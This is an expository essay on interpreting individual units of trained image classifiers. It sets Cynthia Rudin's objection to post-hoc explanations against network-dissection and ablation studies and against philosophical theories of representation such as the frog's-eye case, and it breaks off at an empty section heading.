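# Interpreting the units of a trained neural network when several explanations fit the same behaviour

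## Units, activations and interpretation after training

Interpreting a neural network means explaining what it computes in terms people can follow. Researchers often interpret image-recognition networks one component at a time, noting which pictures make a component active and giving it a name such as "curve", "dog head" or "airplane". The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that such after-the-fact explanations of complex vision models are in the eye of the beholder. Her objection is hard to dismiss partly because two accounts of the same component can contradict each other and still fit everything observed so far, a problem philosophers of science call underdetermination.

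### From pixels to activations

An image classifier takes in a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. The input is three grids of numbers, which give the red, green and blue intensities of the photograph's pixels. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from the ones before, and the numbers in the last layer are the scores. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, use a picture of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. The picture scores 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "Papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf".

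The components of a layer are its units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and puts the total through a simple function. The most popular choice at the time of the review was the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the incoming numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. The result, a, is the unit's activation for that input.

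Much of the work on single units concerns convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and the network uses the same weights at every position because a pattern that appears in one part of an image could appear in any other. One set of weights therefore produces a grid of activations, called a feature map or channel. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube in which two axes give the position in the image, the third gives the channel, and each cell holds one activation. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) examines a network whose fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels with 13 by 13 positions each, so a single photograph produces 43,264 activations in that layer.

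A unit said to detect dogs in an image network is usually a channel, which is the same detector applied everywhere in the picture. Many papers write "neuron" instead, and some reserve that word for a channel at a single position. Networks of this older design end in a few fully connected layers, where each unit takes input from the whole layer below and outputs one number per picture.

### Why units come without names

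Engineers choose the number of layers in a network and the number of units in each, but a training algorithm sets the weights. Engineers start with random weights and give the network a large collection of pictures that people have already labelled by category. The algorithm measures how far the network's scores are from the desired ones, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts the weight to reduce it. It repeats this many times, for what LeCun and colleagues say may be hundreds of millions of weights. The error depends only on the final scores. The training data specify the correct category for a photograph of a Samoyed, but not how the 150th channel of a middle layer should respond to it, so whatever that channel comes to respond to is a by-product of reducing the error.

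In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, the 1986 paper that made back-propagation famous, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams wrote that the proper states of hidden units, the ones between input and output, are "not specified by the task". One of their demonstrations used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship (Colin, "has aunt"), the network had to turn on the output units for the right relatives. It learned from 100 of the 104 possible facts and answered the other four correctly. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked anyone's nationality or age. Yet when the researchers examined the weights of six units in the second layer, they described one as mainly distinguishing English from Italian people, another as encoding a person's generation, and another as encoding the branch of the family.

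Those interpretations were made after training, but they were comparatively safe because the units had only 24 people as possible inputs, and the paper shows the weight for each. An image classifier has too many possible photographs as inputs for anyone to print its response to every one.

In image networks, units in the lowest layers are the easiest to name. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, a catalogue of units in one of Google's classifiers, reports that the first layer of every vision model its authors had looked at consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle. Names for units in higher layers are more informative and easier to dispute. According to LeCun and colleagues, as the layers get higher, units typically respond to arrangements of edges, then to parts of familiar objects, and then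 to whole objects.

### Building interpretability in, or adding it afterwards

*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, distinguishes intrinsic techniques, which train a model to be easier to study or to come with a natural interpretation, from post-hoc techniques, which interpret a model after training. Intrinsic techniques constrain the model itself. A short decision tree is the textbook example of an intrinsically interpretable model, since a person can follow its yes-or-no questions to the answer. Some neural networks designed to be interpretable make predictions by finding similar examples in the training data. Post-hoc techniques leave the model unchanged, so researchers can use them to work out how a model works when someone else trained it for accuracy, perhaps years earlier.

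Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, describe two schools of interpretability with incompatible beliefs. The intrinsic school, for which they cite Rudin, holds that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and that such models can perform as well as black boxes. The other school thinks that people can also explain black boxes, even if it is difficult, and that black boxes will suit more purposes. The main issue between them is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model computes. A false explanation can still convince people, who then trust the model more than they should. Madsen and colleagues think neither school has been fruitful so far.

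A post-hoc account may explain a single prediction, the behaviour of a whole model, or one unit inside it, so a criticism that is fair to one kind of account may not apply to another.

The usual tool for explaining a single prediction is a saliency map, a heatmap that highlights the pixels of the input picture that contributed most to the output. One common method calculates how much the winning category's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. If a network classifies a photograph as a Labrador and the map is brightest around the head, the viewer knows where the decisive pixels are but not whether the ears, the fur or the snout made the difference.

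To explain a whole model's behaviour, researchers sometimes train a simpler surrogate model to imitate it and then interpret the surrogate. The surrogate may match the original's output on every image tested but compute it differently.

Unit-level interpretation examines the components inside a network. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) say they study what a network detects in an image, whereas saliency maps show only which parts of the image affect its decision. They also aim to interpret the network's own computation rather than that of an auxiliary model. The claim that a certain channel responds to floppy ears describes one intermediate step of that computation, for any image. It doesn't explain a prediction on its own, because the prediction also depends on how later layers use the channel's activation.

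Research on explaining individual outputs and research on interpreting a network's internals both go back to the early years of modern deep learning, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024). Explanations of individual outputs drew more attention while classifiers dominated the field. Interest in the internals grew with large pre-trained models, because users wanted to know what the models had learned in general.

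### How units acquired labels

A label is the word or phrase used to interpret a unit. To find one, a researcher usually runs a set of pictures, called the probing dataset, through the network, records the unit's activations, and looks for what the strongly activating pictures have in common. The probing dataset need not be the network's training data. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an automatic labelling method, accepts any set of images, even unannotated ones from the internet, and takes its candidate words from a separate list. But Räuker and colleagues point out that the diversity of the examples limits every method of this kind. If a unit responds to lighthouses and the probing dataset contains none, the researcher will give the unit a different label.

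Zhou and colleagues asked people to label the units of a network trained on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, with no information about the objects in them. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most strongly, cut out the regions responsible, and showed these to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers named the common theme in their own words and marked the images that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the label.

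Many of the labels were objects. Of the 256 units at the top of the convolutional layers, 15 detected buildings, 9 detected people and 6 detected lamps, with each of the six responding to a particular type of lamp. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared in a large set of annotated scenes (0.54). So the detectors seem to have arisen because they helped with the task. Another 115 units in the same layer did not detect objects, and it was unclear whether these were half-trained or belonged to some other scheme, such as one based on textures.

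Bau and colleagues replaced the workers from the earlier study with software that compares each unit with 1,825 visual concepts and picks the best match. They call the procedure network dissection. In the last convolutional layer of another scene classifier, which had 512 units, it found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. It labelled unit 150 "airplane", though the training categories included only places, such as hangars and runways. On a separate collection of photographs, a threshold on that unit's activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, weighting the two groups equally.

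The same paper tests whether the network uses such units by ablation, which means removing a unit, or fixing its activation at some value, and seeing how the output changes. In an example from Räuker and colleagues, if a unit robustly and uniquely detects dogs, the network should get worse at recognising dogs without it. Bau and colleagues set the output of units to zero without retraining the network. Removing the four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts, labelled snow, mountain, house and tree, lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, while accuracy across all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. An overall average can hide such damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) describes a unit whose removal lowered a scene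 classifier's overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, with the loss spread unevenly over the classes.

Ablation can show that a network's output depends on a unit, which looking at images cannot. It is less useful for choosing between descriptions of what the unit detects. For example, removing a unit that responds to snow would make the network worse at recognising ski resorts, but so would removing a unit that responds to any bright white slope.

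OpenAI's *Microscope*, released in 2020, is an online catalogue of visualisations of every unit in the significant layers of several much-studied vision networks. In the announcement, OpenAI gives the example claim that unit 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b, and argues that others should be able to look up those units and judge for themselves. Labelling has since become largely automatic. *LINE* (2026) contrasts methods that choose from a fixed set of labels with newer ones, including its own, in which a language model writes a free description. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) make labels more specific by adding images that resemble the activating ones but leave the unit nearly inactive.

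None of these methods can be checked against a ground truth, which *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) identifies as the difficulty in evaluating labels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) expresses doubt that many units have a single correct description in words. Part of the difficulty is that the same words can describe several units without capturing the differences between them. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, for example, InceptionV1 has several units for floppy ears, which seem to differ slightly in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them.

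Other disagreements are about what a unit responds to, not just how to word its label. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) discuss a unit in AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, that looks like a clear Monarch butterfly detector. Of the 60 pictures that activate it most, 59 show Monarchs, well above the standard that Zhou and colleagues had used. But the 1,241 Monarch pictures that the network classified correctly are scattered over the unit's whole range of activation, and 72 of them leave it at exactly zero. Gale and colleagues conclude that the butterfly label is a mistake and that the unit responds to some unknown features that are more common in pictures of Monarchs than in others. They also grant that how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector" is ultimately a matter of terminology. If one person labels this unit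 "Monarch butterfly" and another labels it "orange patches with black lines", is one of them wrong, and how could anybody tell?

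## Rudin's objection, premise by premise

Rudin, who heads the Interpretable Machine Learning Lab at Duke University, began with models that influence bail decisions and medical diagnoses, not with disputes like the one over the butterfly unit. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that people should stop attaching explanations to such models and instead build models they can follow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) restates the argument as general principles and extends it to the hidden layers of vision networks. The objection that explanations of these networks are in the eye of the beholder combines several points from the two papers, and some of them hold up much better than others when applied to a single unit.

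### The case against separate explanations

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep networks are usually black boxes for the first reason. The explanations she attacks are surrogate models, such as the rule that people who have fallen behind on their current credit are more likely to default on a new loan.

Rudin writes that such explanations "must be wrong". An explanation that matched the original model completely would equal it, and nobody would need the original any more. An explanation simple enough to be useful therefore differs from the model somewhere, and the people who rely on it usually don't know where. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box behind it.

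Rudin's example of a surrogate that gets the outputs right and the computation wrong is a model of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and used it to accuse COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race in all her datasets, so a model that uses race can mimic one that doesn't. The explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" might fit the predictions well and still misdescribe the formula. To her, COMPAS seems nonlinear and may not depend on race beyond those correlations. The later survey is slightly more cautious, calling the dependence of COMPAS on race unclear.

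Rudin's computer vision example is a picture of a dog with two saliency maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the category. A viewer who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing. Rudin complains that researchers tend to show only the map for the correct category, and points out that the maps for all the categories could be identical even if the model were always wrong.

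Rudin and colleagues also give the example of a single unit that fires for both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. One observer might call it a dining-table detector that makes mistakes. Another might say it detects two unrelated things, and a third that it detects a feature they share, perhaps upright supports under a flat top.

### From the examples to the beholder

Neither paper sets out a single argument that runs from these cases to the eye of the beholder. A fair reconstruction has four steps:

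1. A post-hoc explanation is distinct from the computation it explains.
2. Several such explanations fit the same behaviour, though they cannot all be right.
3. Nothing in the network, or in the usual standards for judging explanations, selects one of them.
4. So the observer selects.

COMPAS supports the claim that rival explanations can fit the same behaviour. The husky and the flute bear on the argument only indirectly, because there one explanation fits two different outputs. If the map for the husky would look the same for a flute, it reveals almost nothing about what the network did with the highlighted edges, so many explanations of that remain possible.

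"The observer selects" could mean three things. It might mean that there is no fact about which label is correct. The dining-table unit would then be like a group of stars that one culture calls a plough and another calls a bear. The stars are real, but neither name is more correct. It might instead mean that there is a correct label but the available evidence does not reveal it, so anyone who picks a label is guessing. Or it might be a practical warning that the label may well be right, but nobody should base a biopsy decision on it.

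Rudin's texts support the practical warning most directly, through the claim about evidence. She writes that if we can't know whether an explanation is correct, we can't know whether to trust it or the model. Her texts don't fit the view that there is no fact of the matter, because she complains that ProPublica's account was unfaithful to what COMPAS computes, and an account can only be unfaithful to something definite. She also grants that post-hoc explanations can uncover mistakes. In one case she cites, a network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment and had nothing to do with the patient's health. She says that either an interpretable model or an explainable one would have exposed this.

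The title of Rudin's 2018 paper refers to high-stakes decisions, and her later work returns to them. In her slides for a talk, *Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, she asks whether a patient should get a biopsy and whether a model will still work if the hospital switches equipment. Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes* quotes her as saying that the whole framework of machine learning has to change for higher-stakes work. The survey says that interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes decisions, such as advertising, and for decisions that a person can check afterwards. Her practical warning therefore matters little to a researcher who labels units out of scientific curiosity, and much more to someone who wants to certify a medical network as safe because its units have reassuring labels.

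Rudin's warning carries more weight if interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes, and much of her writing tries to show that they can. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but an algorithm found a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences that had similar rates of true and false positives on data from Broward County, Florida. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while being able to interpret the results and fix the data brought significant improvements. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* (2019), which she co-wrote, describes a competition that asked for a black box and an explanation of it, where one team submitted a fully interpretable model instead. She attributes such results partly to the Rashomon effect, which SPIE's *Beyond the black box* (2024) describes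 as one dataset admitting many equally accurate models. She still held this view in an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, whose full title includes the words "why we don't need black boxes".

However, most of this evidence comes from tables of meaningful variables. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define there, but she maintains that designers can build some interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. The post-hoc school, as Madsen and colleagues describe it, thinks that building in interpretability restricts models too much for them to perform competitively. If that school is right about vision, giving up post-hoc explanation means accepting worse performance, and the practical warning becomes a judgement about whether that loss is acceptable.

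### Can an account be wrong and still explain?

Scientists often explain things with models that are false in detail. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it gives a better explanation of why a sealed can bursts in a fire than a list of every molecule's path would. The philosopher Will Fleisher has defended explainable AI on this ground. If he is right, we can't reject an explanation merely because it differs from the model it explains.

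Rudin would probably answer that physicists know the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures and low temperatures, and use something else there. People who rely on a surrogate model rarely know where it fails. A good idealisation of COMPAS would also simplify how it uses age and criminal history, whereas the race explanation brings in a variable that the formula may not contain. Rudin suggests calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" or "trends", and doesn't object to them under those names. This seems a good answer for surrogates, but anyone who can say what their account omits and where it stops working can still defend it as an idealisation.

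Work on units poses a different problem for Rudin, because a claim about a unit need not involve a second model. Suppose a researcher reports that channel 40 of some layer has a weight of 0.3 on channel 12 of the layer below. This report describes the network itself and can be exactly true, even though it leaves out every other weight. Rudin's argument that a completely faithful explanation would equal the original does not apply here, because it treats a true account as if it had to be complete.

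In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire emphasizes the difference between studying a network's own neurons and circuits and studying a second model trained to approximate the network. He used to think that networks were too tangled to study directly. He now argues that their mechanisms are legible, which would make the second model unnecessary, though he presents this as a working hypothesis.

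Rudin does not object to looking inside networks. Duke Today's *Accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020) describes a method from her own laboratory that shows how much a network uses different concepts as an image passes through its layers. Her answer to Cammarata would more likely come from her complaint about saliency maps, that an explanation can be correct and still leave out so much that it makes no sense. Hardly anyone learns anything from a single weight, so a researcher has to describe the weights in words to produce something people can use. The label "dog head" is a hypothesis about which pictures will activate the unit, and it is no more a part of the network than ProPublica's linear model was a part of COMPAS.

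The first premise therefore holds for labels, but in a weaker form than Rudin's slogan suggests. A label is distinct from the computation, but it is not necessarily wrong, and anyone who has the network can test it because it describes one identifiable component.

### How many explanations really fit?

Explanations can differ without contradicting each other. Rudin mentions a loan applicant who is told that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The bank could also have told her that a higher income would have been enough, and both statements could be true. The second premise requires explanations that do contradict each other, such as "COMPAS uses race" and "COMPAS uses only age and criminal history".

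Surrogates that fit a model loosely can easily contradict each other. Two surrogates that each agree with the model in 90% of cases can disagree with each other in up to 20% if they err on different cases. Surrogates that fit more closely can still give contradictory explanations when the inputs correlate. If nearly everyone in the data with a certain criminal record also belonged to a certain group, a rule about the record and a rule about the group would make nearly the same predictions, however many people from that population one checked.

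But COMPAS is a poor guide to vision networks in one important respect. Its formula was secret, so ProPublica and Rudin had to argue about it from the outside. Rudin remarks that, judging by its documentation, COMPAS would count as an interpretable model if it were not proprietary. Anyone who had the formula could look for race in it, or a proxy for race. Researchers who study an open model like InceptionV1 already know every weight and can run any picture through the network, including pictures that separate things which usually occur together. For example, they could show the dining-table unit a pier, or a table with a single central leg, to find out whether it responds to upright supports under a flat top.

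Rudin could say that photographs are at least as full of correlations as criminal records. The pier has supports, but it also stands outdoors in daylight, as Greek temples do. Breaking one correlation leaves others in place, and there is always another description that nobody has thought of yet.

That is true, but it makes underdetermination a matter of degree. Each well-chosen picture rules out some rival explanations, and how many remain has to be found out for each unit. A well-known unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers long took for two unrelated things. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Cammarata now describes both as pointed, V-shaped contours, partly because V-shaped flames and fox faces activate the unit too. The new description may be wrong, but unlike a name chosen for a group of stars,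 it makes predictions, including about pictures the old description didn't cover.

### What could select among them?

The third premise concerns the usual standards for judging explanations, which Rudin criticizes sharply. People usually judge a surrogate model by how often its outputs agree with the original's, and a saliency map by whether it highlights a sensible region for the correct category. The race explanation of COMPAS could agree with the original's outputs and still be false, and the husky map could highlight a sensible region and still be uninformative. Rudin did not find a better standard in the law either. She noted in 2018 that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and plans for AI regulation require only an explanation, and that it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

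There might still be a standard for choosing among explanations. Rudin uses one when she rejects ProPublica's account because an explanation has to name the features the model really uses. A comparable standard for a unit might require that we can use its label to predict the unit's activation on new pictures, and how the network's output changes when somebody changes that activation. Many labels would fail, so the standard would at least reduce the number of candidates.

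A defender of the premise can appeal to complexity. Publishing the COMPAS formula would probably settle what COMPAS uses, because people could read it. But even with all the weights of a vision network, researchers still have to work out what its units detect. They have had the weights of InceptionV1 for years and still disagree.

This reply confuses the question of which images activate the unit with the question of how to word its label. The weights determine the unit's activation for every possible image, so they do count against any description that gets the activations wrong. But the weights contain no words. If "upright supports under a flat top" and "colonnades and things shaped like them" predict the activations equally well, nothing further in the network could favour one phrase, and whoever writes the label would have to choose. Rudin's own case doesn't need the claim that there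 is no fact of the matter. That claim is most plausible when the labels differ only in vocabulary, and much less plausible when one label predicts that a picture of a pier will activate the unit and another predicts that it won't.

### The observer in Rudin's own definition

Rudin's remedy needs an observer as well. In her 2018 paper she calls interpretability a domain-specific notion with no all-purpose definition, and says that an interpretable model usually obeys constraints that make it "useful to someone" or that reflect what experts know about the domain. Rudin and colleagues turn this into their first principle and write it as an optimisation problem. Training looks for the model f that minimises

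(1/n) Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C × InterpretabilityPenalty(f)

and that also satisfies a fixed interpretability constraint. The z's are the n training examples, and the loss measures the model's errors on them. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to follow, and C sets how much accuracy the designer would give up to make it easier.

People choose the penalty, the constraint and C. For a table of patient records, the penalty might count the conditions in a decision tree, since shorter trees are easier to read. A similar penalty would make no sense for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. According to the survey, the right definition of interpretability may not be clear at first and may need several rounds of refinement with domain experts. The survey also compares measures of interpretability to the many measures of accuracy, and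 calls a complete list of either futile.

Rudin would have to agree, to some extent, that interpretability too depends on who is judging. Her best answer is that in her scheme designers put their preferences into the objective before training, where other people can read and criticise them, and the finished model has to meet them. Designers with different preferences end up with different models, and each model's reasoning is open to view. With post-hoc labels, the preferences enter after training, when somebody looks at the images that activate a unit most strongly and picks a phrase, so two observers can give conflicting accounts of the same unit in the same network.

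The answer works best for models like the three-rule alternative to COMPAS, where anybody who can read the rules knows what the model does. It is weaker for images, because somebody still has to look at a visual explanation and say what it shows. For images, the survey recommends networks that give people "a visual understanding of intermediate computations", and it accepts that some useful models will be only partially interpretable.

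Researchers who label units after training could also decide what would count as a correct label before they look at any pictures. So far they have not agreed on a standard, as the reaction to Cammarata's essay showed. According to IBTimes UK, only about 2% of neurons were judged readable in a project he ran at OpenAI in 2023. From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, he now estimates that close to 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look to him like mixtures. The two percentages come from different models and different tools, so a looser definition may not explain the whole gap. But counting single-meaning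 neurons can't settle the argument while Cammarata and Nanda disagree about what a single meaning is.

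## What it means for a unit to respond to something

Someone who says that a unit detects open water may be making any of four claims:

- The correlation claim: the unit's activation tends to be higher for pictures with open water than for pictures without it.
- The peak claim: open water activates the unit more than anything else does.
- The use claim: later layers treat the unit's activation as a sign of open water.
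- The function claim: training gave the unit the job of signalling open water, so it makes a mistake if it fires at something else.

The labels that Zhou and colleagues collected from workers are based on evidence for peak claims, while the accuracy of Bau and colleagues' airplane unit supports a correlation claim. The Monarch unit in AlexNet does well on evidence for a peak claim but badly on evidence for a correlation claim.

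Each claim can be true while the other three are false. Suppose that every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass, and that a unit responds to grass. Its activation then correlates with the presence of cows. But an empty lawn activates the unit more than any cow does, later layers use its activation as a sign of grass, and the unit helped during training because it responded to grass.

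Suppose that a chequerboard of purple and green pixels activates some unit more than any other input could. If no photograph contains that pattern, the unit's activation can't correlate with it in photographs. Later layers can't have learned to use the activation as evidence of chequerboards, and training can't have shaped the unit to detect them.

A use claim can be true on its own. For example, an engineer could add a unit to a trained network, with random incoming weights and outgoing weights copied from a unit for open water. Whenever the new unit fired, later layers would raise the scores for ships and beaches, as they would for water, even though its activation would have nothing to do with water and training would have given it no function.

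Things can also keep a function they no longer perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a pineal gland, which has the function of secreting melatonin even if it malfunctions and can't secrete any. If training shaped a unit to signal water, and somebody then scrambled its incoming weights and cut its outgoing ones, we could still say that the unit's function is to signal water.

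Correlation is the easiest of the four to find. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, even if nothing reads them. The paper argues that a state represents something only if later operations are sensitive to what the state is about. According to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), neuroscientists have likewise found that the activity of individual neurons often isn't enough to show how a brain computes.

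### Boats and open water

Even a correlation claim can be hard to pin down. Say that a unit fires when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. Two numbers then measure how well a label fits the unit on a given set of pictures:

precision = pictures that fit the label and make the unit fire ÷ all pictures that make the unit fire

recall = pictures that fit the label and make the unit fire ÷ all pictures that fit the label

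In an invented probing dataset of 1,000 pictures, 100 show both a boat and open water, and the rest show neither. The unit fires on 90 of those 100 and on no other pictures. "Boat" has a precision of 90/90, or 1, and a recall of 90/100, or 0.9, and "water" has the same scores. The two concepts would score the same as each other whatever the unit did, because they are coextensive in this dataset, meaning that they apply to exactly the same pictures.

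To separate them, a researcher adds 20 pictures of boats on trailers and 20 of empty seas.

| Pictures | Number | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Boat and open water | 100 | 90 |
| Boat on a trailer | 20 | 1 |
| Empty sea | 20 | 18 |
| Neither | 900 | 0 |

The unit now fires on 109 pictures, of which 108 show water and 91 show a boat. Each label fits 120 pictures. "Water" has a precision of 108/109, or 0.99, and a recall of 108/120, or 0.90. "Boat" drops to a precision of 91/109, or 0.83, and a recall of 91/120, or 0.76.

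"Boat" is a worse explanation than these totals suggest. The unit fires on 90% of the pictures with open water, whether or not they include a boat, and on only 5% of the pictures with a boat but no water. "Boat" has a precision of 0.83 because most of the pictures of open water in the dataset include a boat. If the researcher had added 200 pictures of empty sea instead of 20, and the unit had fired on the same share of them, the precision of "boat" would have fallen to 0.34 without any change in the unit. The overlap scores in many labelling methods depend similarly on the choice of pictures.

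"Water" may not be the right label either. Suppose the water is blue and rippled in all 108 water pictures that made the unit fire, and grey or glassy in the 12 that did not. Suppose also that the one boat on a trailer that made the unit fire was parked in front of a crumpled blue tarpaulin. If no other picture contains a blue textured area, the label "blue textured area" scores 1 on both measures and beats "water".

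The researcher could next try a muddy brown river and a blue woollen blanket. If the unit fires on the blanket but not on the river, that is strong evidence against the label "water", but "blue textured area" and "blue area with fine horizontal lines" might fit equally well. The researcher would need more pictures to choose between those two.

### The frog's eye

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when studying frogs. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while they used magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of its eye. Earlier researchers had tested such fibres mainly with small spots of light and sorted them by whether they responded to light going on, going off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that such findings could be true but misleading,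 because a frog needs to find food and avoid enemies, not measure points of light. They therefore showed the frog a wide range of objects, including some it might eat and some it might flee.

One group of fibres responded to small dark objects moving through a patch of the visual field. These fibres responded to the corner of a large dark square but not to its straight edge. When the researchers waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, a fibre of this type did not respond. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

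Lettvin and colleagues named each group of fibres after the quality that excited it most, so the names are peak claims. They explained that they could hardly measure the response to every combination of properties, because there were too many variables. They officially called the fibres that responded most to small dark objects "net convexity detectors", but admitted they had been tempted to call them "bug perceivers". The second name also suggests a function, which doesn't follow from the recordings. They also reported that a frog will leap at any object that is the size of an insect and moves like one, and will starve among food that doesn't move.

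Philosophers usually discuss a state further inside the frog that makes it shoot out its tongue. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, lists the main candidates for what this state represents: a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving thing. All three fit the frog's ordinary life, because most small dark things that move near a frog are edible flies. When an air-gun pellet sets off the tongue, the state is wrong if it means "fly" but right if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

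### How could a unit be wrong?

The simplest theory of what a state represents is that it stands for whatever causes it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that this theory makes mistakes impossible. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone glimpses a piece of crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The paper has caused the state that cats normally cause, so on the simple theory the state stands for "cat or crumpled paper", and the person made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another "or" to the state's meaning.

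Labels for units face the same problem. If what the unit detects is defined as whatever makes it fire, the blue tarpaulin is one of the things it detects. We can call it a false alarm only if we have some standard other than the firing itself. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander looked for that standard in functions, which they took to come from natural selection or, in some versions, from learning.

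For Dretske, a state of type R indicates C if, under certain background conditions, the probability of C given R is 1. He then proposed that R represents what it has the function of indicating. Since things can fail to perform their functions, R can occur without C and be wrong.

Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The bacteria's magnets have then misrepresented something if their function is to indicate where the safe sediment is, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured indicating both, because the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. Dretske later suggested that only creatures able to learn new ways of detecting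 the same thing have states with a definite meaning. The usual objection is that this seems to rule out definite meanings for inborn perception.

Millikan looks at the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the frog, this is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. It helped the frog's ancestors survive by feeding them, which it could do only when there was food in front of them. So on her theory, the state means "there is frog food here now" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, revised entry). Neander objects that the food also had to be free of infection and that there had to be no crow standing by to eat the frog, and asks why the meaning shouldn't include these conditions. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to anything that carries information about infections or crows. Critics dispute whether this solves the problem.

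Neander thinks that the state represents a small, dark, moving thing. A frog that snaps at an inedible pellet is working as designed, and she finds it strange to say that its visual system has made an error. But the state also has causes, such as a pattern of light on the retina, that come before the visual system recognises a small, dark thing. Bergman reports that many philosophers think Neander has failed to explain why the state doesn't represent that pattern instead.

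The same choices arise for the unit that fired at the tarpaulin. Suppose that later layers use it to raise the score for "ship". On a view like Millikan's, the label depends on what must be in the image for this use to succeed. If that is water, the tarpaulin caused a false alarm. But the use succeeds only when there are ships on the water, and it is hard to say why the label should leave them out. On a view like Neander's, the unit correctly signalled a blue textured area, and the mistake happened in later layers. A defender of that view then has to explain why the label shouldn't be a list of pixel values. Such a label may be less of a problem for a network than for a frog, because pixels are all the network ever receives.

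Philosophers have not settled the frog's case. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that the existing answers fail and offers a new one. Bergman thinks there is nothing to solve, because in some cases the state has no single definite meaning. He argues that this best explains why Millikan and Neander disagree even about which answer a good theory should give. Disagreement alone is weak evidence for that, because philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers. Stronger evidence is that "small, dark, moving thing" and "food" both belong in a full explanation of how the state helped frogs survive.

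### Harding's three criteria

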